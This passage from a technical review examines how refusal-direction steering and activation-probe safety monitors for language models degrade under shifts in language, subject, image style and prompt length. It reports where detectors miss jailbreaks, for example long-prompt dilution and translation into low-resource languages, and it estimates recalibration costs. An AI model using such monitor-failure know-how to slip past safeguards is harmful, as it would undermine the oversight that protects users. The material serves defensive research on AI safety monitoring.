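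For the image-conditioning direction, the equivalent measurement is the length of each prompt's shift. Yin and colleagues set their optional gate at the calibration median, so it should open on about half of familiar images. A very different share means the lengths have changed. Yin and colleagues report that the gate barely reduces refusal recovery, from 21.9 to 21.6 points on nine combinations of model and layer. But 21.9 is their average for all 15 combinations, and the nine average 26.9 in their separate results, so the gate may have reduced recovery by about 5 points.

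A defender can't detect a change in the harmful prompts by monitoring only harmless traffic. In tests for Google's Gemini, one detector missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts but flagged only 0.5% of long harmless prompts (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A developer who looked only at harmless traffic would have thought the detector was working well.

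The next step is to label a small set of new prompts, perhaps 30 harmful and 30 harmless, and score them on the old direction. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC, so a drop means that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts has shrunk, turned or moved to another layer, or that the spread has grown. Thirty of each is enough to tell the calibration set's AUROC of 0.998 from the shrunken gap's 0.87, but barely enough to tell 0.87 from the turned gap's 0.96, since the margin of error is about 0.09 either way. The harmful prompts should include some that the model currently answers.

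**The direction's stability.** If a new direction clearly beats the old one on held-out labelled prompts, as in the worked example, this suggests that the gap has turned. If neither direction does well, the gap may have shrunk, the new estimate may be too noisy, or the signal may be elsewhere in the model. The split-half cosine can help identify a noisy estimate, and repeating the test at other layers and token positions can help find a signal that has moved.

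The token position a detector reads can greatly affect how many attacks it catches. Fomin's classifier caught 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the last token before the reply. For malicious instructions inside emails, it caught 71% at the first position and 29% at the second. A layer and position chosen as the best of many on a small set of prompts will look better than they are, so the final comparison needs prompts that weren't used to choose them.

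**A paired behavioural test.** A direction can separate prompts well without controlling refusal, or control refusal despite a low cosine, so the last check is whether the model actually refuses. The developer runs each harmful prompt without steering, with the stored direction, and with a random direction of the same length. A refusal scores 1 and an answer scores 0. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the random direction's score from the stored direction's score, then averages the differences across prompts. Each prompt is compared with itself, so the result isn't distorted by some prompts being easier to refuse than others.

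Yin and colleagues used this design with 47 to 65 prompts per combination. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average difference was 46.0 points, with a margin of error of 12.4. At the early layer of the 13B version, it was 4.6 points with a margin of 6.7, which could be chance. With samples of this size, a developer can detect a large effect but not a modest decline from one language to another. The developer also needs to run harmless prompts, because a direction could beat the random control by making the model refuse everything.

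A random direction is a fairly weak control because it lies mostly along axes where activations hardly vary, and later layers may not respond to it. A stronger control would be to take two random groups of harmless prompts, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and scale the result to the same length.

### Withholding a whole language, subject or image style

A developer can also test for misfits before any new users arrive, by leaving one kind of prompt out of the calibration set and treating it as new:

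1. Sort the labelled prompts into groups, such as languages, subjects or image styles.
2. Leave out one group. Choose the direction, layer, strength and threshold using only the others.
3. Test the defence on the group that was left out, and on unused prompts from the groups that were included.
4. Repeat for every group.

The difference between the two results in step 3 shows how much performance the defence loses on an unfamiliar group. The worst group matters more than the average because its users get the least protection. Some groups are harder than others whatever the calibration, so it helps to calibrate on the withheld group as well and compare the results. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) does this for toxicity, comparing classifiers trained on English with classifiers trained on each language's own data.

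Fomin applied the test to 18 public collections of prompts, about 105,000 in all, which cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text. These are the AUROCs when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and when the classifier had never seen the collection:

| Model | Familiar collections | Withheld collections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
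| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The ordinary test gave almost no warning of these drops and couldn't show which collections would be hardest. On Llama, the classifier detected 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was withheld, although both consist of direct harmful requests. The same classifier detected 99% of one set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the classifier for the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

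Part of each drop may come from offsets between the collections' scores. Fomin pooled the scores of all the withheld collections before computing the AUROC, so a collection whose scores are all too high or too low reduces it even if that collection's harmful and harmless prompts are in the right order.

The withheld groups have to be broad enough that no close substitute stays in the calibration set. When Fomin withheld AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the classifier's accuracy on them averaged 71.1%. When he withheld both together, it fell to 44.6%, because each had been a good substitute for the other. Similarly, a developer who withholds Norwegian but keeps Danish and Swedish learns little about how the defence will do in Tamil. If the calibration set contains the English version of a translated test request, the request isn't new, so the developer has to separate the prompts by request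 as well as by language.

These classifiers learned from tens of thousands of prompts, so the numbers may not apply to a direction estimated from 128 prompts. Fomin also tested a simpler method that measures a prompt's distance from the harmful and harmless averages, which is closer to a difference in means. It was less accurate on withheld collections (76.0% compared with 81.8%).

No one seems to have run this test with the image-conditioning direction. A first version could calibrate on three of the audit's four attack collections and test on the fourth, such as FigStep.

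### Activation monitors in deployed systems

The detectors that Kramár and colleagues developed are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Google DeepMind has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team found that a change in the length of the prompt was enough to break several standard designs, even though the requests themselves were of a familiar kind. All but the last of these probes trained only on short prompts:

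| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, in short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

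The long prompts contain up to a million tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere among them. Averaging the scores of all the tokens dilutes the request. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score. The windowed probe averages the scores of ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. This works nearly as well as training on long prompts.

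A refusal direction measured at the last token avoids this problem because it doesn't average over the prompt. But its calibration prompts are usually short too, so a developer whose users paste in whole documents should make long prompts one of the groups withheld from calibration.

Kramár and colleagues also set the threshold on prompts that differed from the test prompts. For example, none of the ordinary harmless prompts used to set it involved coding, while all of those in the test did. No probe did best on every kind of shift, and the one they selected for further work still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

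They then had a language model classify the prompts with uncertain scores. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error are wide. A defender could also use this system to watch for shifts. If more prompts in one language get uncertain scores, their distribution has changed, and the language model's classifications can serve as provisional labels for the checks above. The defender would still need to send the language model some prompts at random, because a badly misplaced threshold can misclassify prompts whose scores look certain.

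Some shifts cause less trouble. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes for harmful intent stayed nearly perfect on jailbreaks that weren't in their training data, while probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports the opposite for a system that detects personal data in English and Japanese messages to the agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Its sparse autoencoder probes carried over from synthetic to real messages much better than the other probes. Fomin found that ordinary probes did better on Llama and sparse autoencoder probes did better on Gemma, so a developer can't safely choose a design from someone else's results.

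### When the measure of refusal shifts too

The behavioural test depends on deciding which answers are refusals, and this can also become less accurate in a new language or domain. Many studies use a list of typical refusal words, but Siu and colleagues point out that such a list can miss a refusal that opens with "Here's why I cannot help". An English list would miss nearly all refusals in Thai, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the defence had failed there.

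Automatic judges are more flexible, but many of them work best in English. Translating the answers into English first, as the PolyRefuse paper did, adds the translator's errors to the classifier's. Ivanova used the same classifier but doesn't state whether she translated the answers.

A little algebra shows how such errors distort a comparison. Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals. The measured rate is

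$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose that $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.05 in English, but 0.70 and 0.20 in another language. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both, the refusal rate measured by the judge is 86% in English and 65% in the other language. The measured effect of a defence also shrinks, because it equals the true effect multiplied by $s - f$. A defence that raises the true refusal rate by 40 points in both languages appears to raise it by 36 in English and 20 in the other.

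The audit by Yin and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter even in one language. Their main results use a word list applied to the start of the answer. As a check, they had Llama 3.1 8B judge the answers as well, and the two methods agreed on only 0.43 of the labels:

| | Word list | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate with the attack image, no defence | 0.11 to 0.32 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
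| Average gain from the image-conditioning direction | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Yin and colleagues explain that the judge counts evasive answers and soft refusals that the word list misses. The gain is smaller under the judge partly because there is little room for improvement. The direction still raised refusals in 14 of the 15 combinations, and raised them more than the random control did in 13, so both measures support the finding that its effect is specific.

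The estimated size of the problem depends on whether the judge or the word list is right. According to the judge, these models already refuse or avoid most of the attacks without any defence, but according to the word list, they comply with most of them. The judge isn't an obvious standard either, since small changes in the wording of its instructions can alter a model's verdicts. When Fomin used the same Llama model to look for malicious instructions hidden in documents, it detected between 11% and 93% of them depending on how he phrased the task, and its false alarm rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

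A developer can measure $s$ and $f$ by having a fluent speaker label about a hundred answers in the new language. The true refusal rate is then approximately

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

The sample should include answers with and without steering, because steering can produce garbled or evasive text that the judge handles differently. If $s$ and $f$ differ between steered and unsteered answers, each group needs its own correction. The speaker should also record whether an answer gives any harmful help, since a confused reply is neither a proper refusal nor a harmful answer.

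## What does re-calibration cost?

Re-estimating a direction takes a few hundred runs of the model, which one GPU finishes in minutes. Most of the cost is labour, because someone has to write or translate the prompts, check them, choose a new strength or threshold, and test whether the model now refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

### The estimate itself

Yin and colleagues used 50 to 97 calibration prompts for each combination of model and layer. The model processes each prompt once with a benign image and once without, so one estimate takes 100 to 194 forward passes (runs of an input through the layers). They report that this takes minutes on one GPU and requires no attack examples.

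The claim about attack examples is true of the images but not quite of the text. The calibration prompts came from the attack collections, and the model had refused all of them as plain text, so a developer who repeats the procedure in Thai needs harmful Thai prompts that the model already refuses. The formula would also work with harmless requests, but the audit didn't test a direction estimated from them.

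The text pipeline in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* needs more for each language:

| | Image-conditioning direction | Refusal direction in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the estimate | 50–97 | 128 harmful, 128 harmless |
| Forward passes for the estimate | 100–194 | 256 |
| Choice of layer | three fixed depths | search over all layers and several token positions |
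| Other language-specific work | none reported | a list of refusal words for each model |
| Harmful prompts for testing | 47–65 | 572 |

The search takes more computation than the estimate. For Llama 3.1 8B, it tests 160 candidate vectors by removing each one while the model reads 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. This takes 10,240 passes, 40 times as many as the estimate. The passes are short because the score depends only on the first token of the reply.

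The number of harmful prompts needed can also grow quickly, because the pipeline discards those that the model seems likely to answer. If the share it keeps equals the model's refusal rate, 128 usable prompts take about 131 candidates in English on Llama, 750 in Yoruba on the same model, and 1,600 in Tajik on the Qwen model that Ivanova tested. The pipeline therefore needs the most candidates in the languages where it gives the worst directions.

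### Translation, review and testing

Machine translation costs almost nothing, but someone who speaks the language has to check that each harmful prompt is still harmful after translation. Each language has 732 prompts to check, with 128 for estimating the refusal direction, 32 for validation and 572 for testing. At a minute each, the review takes about 12 hours. A new subject may instead need an expert, such as a pharmacist to judge which questions about doses are dangerous.

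The developer then needs enough test prompts to see whether refusal has fallen, and whether the repair has restored it. For two separate groups of prompts with refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for the number in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

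| What the test should detect | Prompts per condition |
|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts falls from 60% to 40% | 97 |
| Refusal of harmful prompts falls from 60% to 50% | 388 |
| Refusal of harmless prompts rises from 5% to 10% | 435 |

So detecting even a large fall in the refusal rate takes as many prompts as the audit's largest calibration set. An unreliable judge raises the number. In the earlier example, the judge recognised 70% of refusals and mistook 20% of other answers for refusals. With those error rates, a fall in the true refusal rate from 60% to 40% would be measured as a fall from 50% to 40%, and the test would need 388 prompts per condition instead of 97.

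Running the old and new calibrations on the same prompts takes fewer prompts than testing them on separate sets, because each prompt serves as its own comparison. Suppose that after the repair, 25% of all prompts go from an answer to a refusal and 5% go from a refusal to an answer. About 57 prompts would be enough to detect this net gain of 20 percentage points in refusals.

### The strength needs its own calibration

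Yin and colleagues set the strength to 1 in their main experiments, so that the subtraction is as long as the shift the image causes. They checked this choice on 40 attack prompts at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 23 | 29 |

The paper describes a plateau between strengths of 1 and 1.5, but the refusal rate rose from 32.5% to 57.5% over that range. At a strength of 2 it reached 72.5% and was still rising. The sweep therefore doesn't support 1 as a stable default, and it can't show which strength is best.

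Based on a rough calculation, most of the recovered refusals seem to come from subtracting more than is needed to cancel the image's effect. On this model and layer, an attack image moves a typical prompt about 12.5 units along the stored direction (a shift of 20.1 units at a cosine of 0.62), and a strength of 0.62 is enough to undo this. But the model refused only 5 of the 40 prompts at a strength of 0.5 and 7 at 0.75, compared with 4 without the defence. A strength of 1 moves the activation about 8 units past its text-only position, and a strength of 2 moves it about 28 units past.

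If so, a strength of 2 could also make the model refuse harmless questions about pictures. The sweep used only attack prompts, so it doesn't measure this. To calibrate the strength properly, a developer would run harmful and harmless prompts at each setting, then confirm the chosen strength on prompts not used in the sweep. With eight settings and 50 prompts of each kind, the sweep alone requires generating and judging 800 answers.

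### How the costs multiply

Suppose a developer supports 14 languages, 5 subjects and 4 image styles, and calibrates the image-conditioning direction separately for every combination. This requires $14 \times 5 \times 4 = 280$ calibrations, or 28,000 to 54,320 forward passes at one layer of one model. At five minutes per calibration, one GPU would finish in about a day. The passes without an image don't depend on image style, so reusing them lowers the total to between 17,500 and 33,950 forward passes.

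Labour is harder to reduce. The developer needs 3,500 to 6,790 texts, because each of the 70 pairs of language and subject needs its own set. At a minute per answer, a fluent speaker would then need about 467 hours to judge 100 answers for each of the 280 combinations. Tests for over-refusal would add to this.

The developer could use far fewer passes by assuming that the effects of language, subject and style add up. They would calibrate one base combination, then change one factor at a time, which takes 21 calibrations (1 base, 13 other languages, 4 other subjects and 3 other styles) and 2,100 to 4,074 passes. This would miss any problem specific to one combination, such as a model that handles screenshots well in English but not in Thai. The developer could check whether the assumption is reasonable by testing a few unusual combinations.

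Every new model needs its own directions too. Kim and Han's shared reference prompts could reduce labelling, because a new model can receive the averaged refusal direction without labelled prompts of its own. Two source models were nearly enough. But the method assumes that the new model resembles the source models. In the shared coordinates, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and those four. The developer would still have to test the transferred direction. So far, the method also covers only text refusal directions, not the effect of images.

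### Alternatives to separate calibration

| Approach | Preparation for a new kind of prompt | Extra work on each request | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled direction | some labelled prompts for the shared set | none | one threshold or strength suits some groups badly |
| Separate directions with a router | a full calibration and test | classifying the prompt | wrong choices by the router, and poor directions from small samples |
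| A correction for each prompt | prompts for refitting the rule | from a small calculation to a whole extra pass | harmless prompts outside the calibration set get steered |
| A gate | a new threshold, at least | one comparison | the gate opens or stays shut for a whole group |
| Further safety training | many labelled examples and a training run | none | stored directions may no longer fit |

**Pooling.** A developer can put prompts from every language or style into one calibration set and estimate a single direction. If $k$ groups have directions of equal length, and every pair has a cosine of $c$, the average direction has this cosine with each of them:

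$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}}$$

With 14 languages and $c = 0.6$, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.79 with each language's own direction, compared with 0.6 for a direction borrowed from another language. In the earlier worked example, using the pooled direction instead of a borrowed one lowers the share of harmful prompts missed at the old threshold from 34% to 12%.

A pooled threshold is less helpful. Suppose half the groups have the original averages and the other half have the offset of +1.5. The pooled threshold is then 2.75, and the gate misses 10.6% of harmful prompts in the first half and falsely flags 10.6% of harmless prompts in the second. With separate thresholds, both rates would be 2.3%. One pooled direction with a threshold for each group is therefore a sensible first attempt. Aziz and colleagues' results with their ten-language direction give this approach some support.

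There is little direct evidence on pooling for images. When Liu and colleagues added some of the target jailbreaks to the calibration set for CMRM, the result improved on one model and got slightly worse on the other. Each class also needs the same mix of languages and subjects, or differences in language and subject become part of the direction.

When each group of prompts has its own refusal direction, a classifier has to send each prompt to the direction estimated for its group. The classifier's mistakes matter most when the directions differ a lot. If the right direction misses 2.3% of harmful prompts and the wrong one misses 34%, a classifier that is right 95% of the time gives an overall miss rate of 3.9%, and one that is right 80% of the time gives 8.6%. Attackers could also mix languages to confuse the classifier.

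*IDEEA* (2026) clusters activations instead of using labelled groups, then steers each input with the cluster direction that best matches it. Its tests aimed to make answers more truthful, so refusals were an unwanted side effect. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of answers were refusals when steering used a fixed direction, compared with 8% for one version of the input-dependent method. Choosing among directions can therefore reduce side effects, but *IDEEA* didn't use the method to defend against harmful requests.

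### Corrections for each prompt

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the strength from prompt to prompt. One direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to harmful prompts that it refuses. The further a prompt lies on the answering side, the harder the defence pushes it towards refusal:

$$\lambda_r = w_r \cdot \text{pos} + b_r$$

Here $\text{pos}$ is the prompt's position along the direction, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ come from trying different strengths on harmful prompts that the model answers and recording which strengths make it refuse. The defence uses a second direction to identify prompts that look harmless and push them back towards being answered. It also needed a small set of jailbreaks and a grid search for final adjustments. Refitting the defence in a new language therefore takes many trial answers, although using it afterwards takes little compute.

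One of the seven attacks in their test translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. These are the percentages of such attacks that failed, where InferAligner is another steering defence:

| Model | No defence | CAST gate | InferAligner | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 46 | 82 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 9 | 94 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 4 | 93 | 86 |

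The gains are large, but Zhao and colleagues measured over-refusal only on general test sets, not on harmless prompts in the languages of the attack. Aziz and colleagues included such prompts in their comparison and found that AdaSteer refused too many of them. Some of the gains may therefore come from refusing nearly everything in those languages.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a correction from each activation:

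$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda \Delta \mathbf{h}$$

They first find the directions in which a large set of harmless activations hardly varies from zero, and let $\Delta$ respond only to those, so the correction for familiar harmless prompts is close to zero. They then fit $\Delta$ so that it turns harmful activations into the refusal direction. The fit has an exact formula and needs no gradual training. These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

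| Defence | Jailbreaks blocked | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 92 | 81 |
| Fixed vector on every prompt | 100 | 4 | 65 |
| CAST gate | 81 | 90 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 | 91 | 84 |

The weak point under distribution shift is the harmless set. If a new language adds an offset $\mathbf{o}$ to a harmless activation, the correction becomes

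$$\Delta(\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{o}) = \Delta\mathbf{h} + \Delta\mathbf{o}$$

The first term is still near zero, but the second may not be, because the matrix ignores only the variation that the harmless set contained. The remedy is to add harmless prompts in the new language and recompute the matrix. These are much easier to get than harmful prompts, but Llama has 4,096 numbers per token, and a few hundred examples can't cover every way those numbers vary.

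The results of these methods also depend on who runs them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which uses a single adjustable strength for each token, reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than AlphaSteer on three models. In its tests, AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5 7B, although Sheng and colleagues had used AlphaSteer to block 97% of attacks on that model with little loss of ability.

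Some corrections add time to every request. The image-conditioning subtraction needs an extra pass, and ShiftDC needs a caption. Yin and colleagues point out that scaling by the average shift in the calibration set removes the extra pass, but a developer who makes this change has to calibrate the strength for that version.

### Gates

A gate can be the easiest defence to adjust, because a shift common to all its scores requires only a new threshold. Without that adjustment, in the maths results above, all three models that Sheng and colleagues tested scored zero on two sets of maths problems when the CAST gate was on. They suggest that the gate mistook the problems for malicious prompts. The gate hardly affected Llama's answers to alarming but harmless questions, so a developer who used only those to test for over-refusal would have missed the failure. Checking the gate's scores on a few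 dozen maths problems would have revealed it.

The scores of exactly zero in six tests could also be due to a fault in the implementation. Zhao and colleagues tested CAST on the same three models and got quite different results. On Gemma, their version blocked 8% of attacks that use a well-known role-play prompt, up from 6% without a defence. The version that Sheng and colleagues tested blocked 91%, up from 0%. The attack prompts may not have been identical, but a gap this large suggests that the settings matter a great deal.

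*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) replaces the on-off switch with a gradual one. It subtracts the average activation of neutral prompts, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and steers in proportion to what remains along the text refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$:

$$\mathbf{s} = \max\big(0,\; (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \cdot \hat{\mathbf{d}}\big)\, \hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

This needs no extra passes. A developer could correct for an offset by measuring $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ again on neutral prompts of the new kind, which don't need harm labels. But the push gets weaker as the gap shrinks. In the worked example, the average harmful prompt would get a push of 4 in the calibration language and only 1.6 in the language with the shrunken gap, even though the model may need a stronger push there.

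*ALTSTEER* (2026) also steers only when an internal signal triggers it. It starts with a refusal and gradually moves the answer towards a constructive alternative. This could be more useful to the person asking, but it adds a second direction and a schedule of steering strengths, and a new language could disrupt both.

### Editing the weights and further training

A developer can also build the direction into the model permanently. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, estimate it from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then change every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

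$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{\mathbf{s}}\, \bar{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ is the refusal direction and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average row of $W$. For a typical input, each matrix now adds a little more of the refusal direction. In Yi 6B, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with harmless ones fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, refusals rose less, from 90.4% to 99.3%, and harmless compliance fell more, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

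The edit adds no computation to each request, but it applies to every language and subject. If it causes too many refusals in Hausa, the developer can't weaken it for Hausa alone. The edit also amplifies a direction the model already has, so it is a poor substitute for training when that direction barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In that case, further safety training is the more promising option, and it worked across several languages for Krasnodębska and colleagues. It is also the most expensive, since it requires good examples of refusals and helpful answers in each language. Training also changes the activations, so the developer should train before calibrating to avoid having to calibrate twice.
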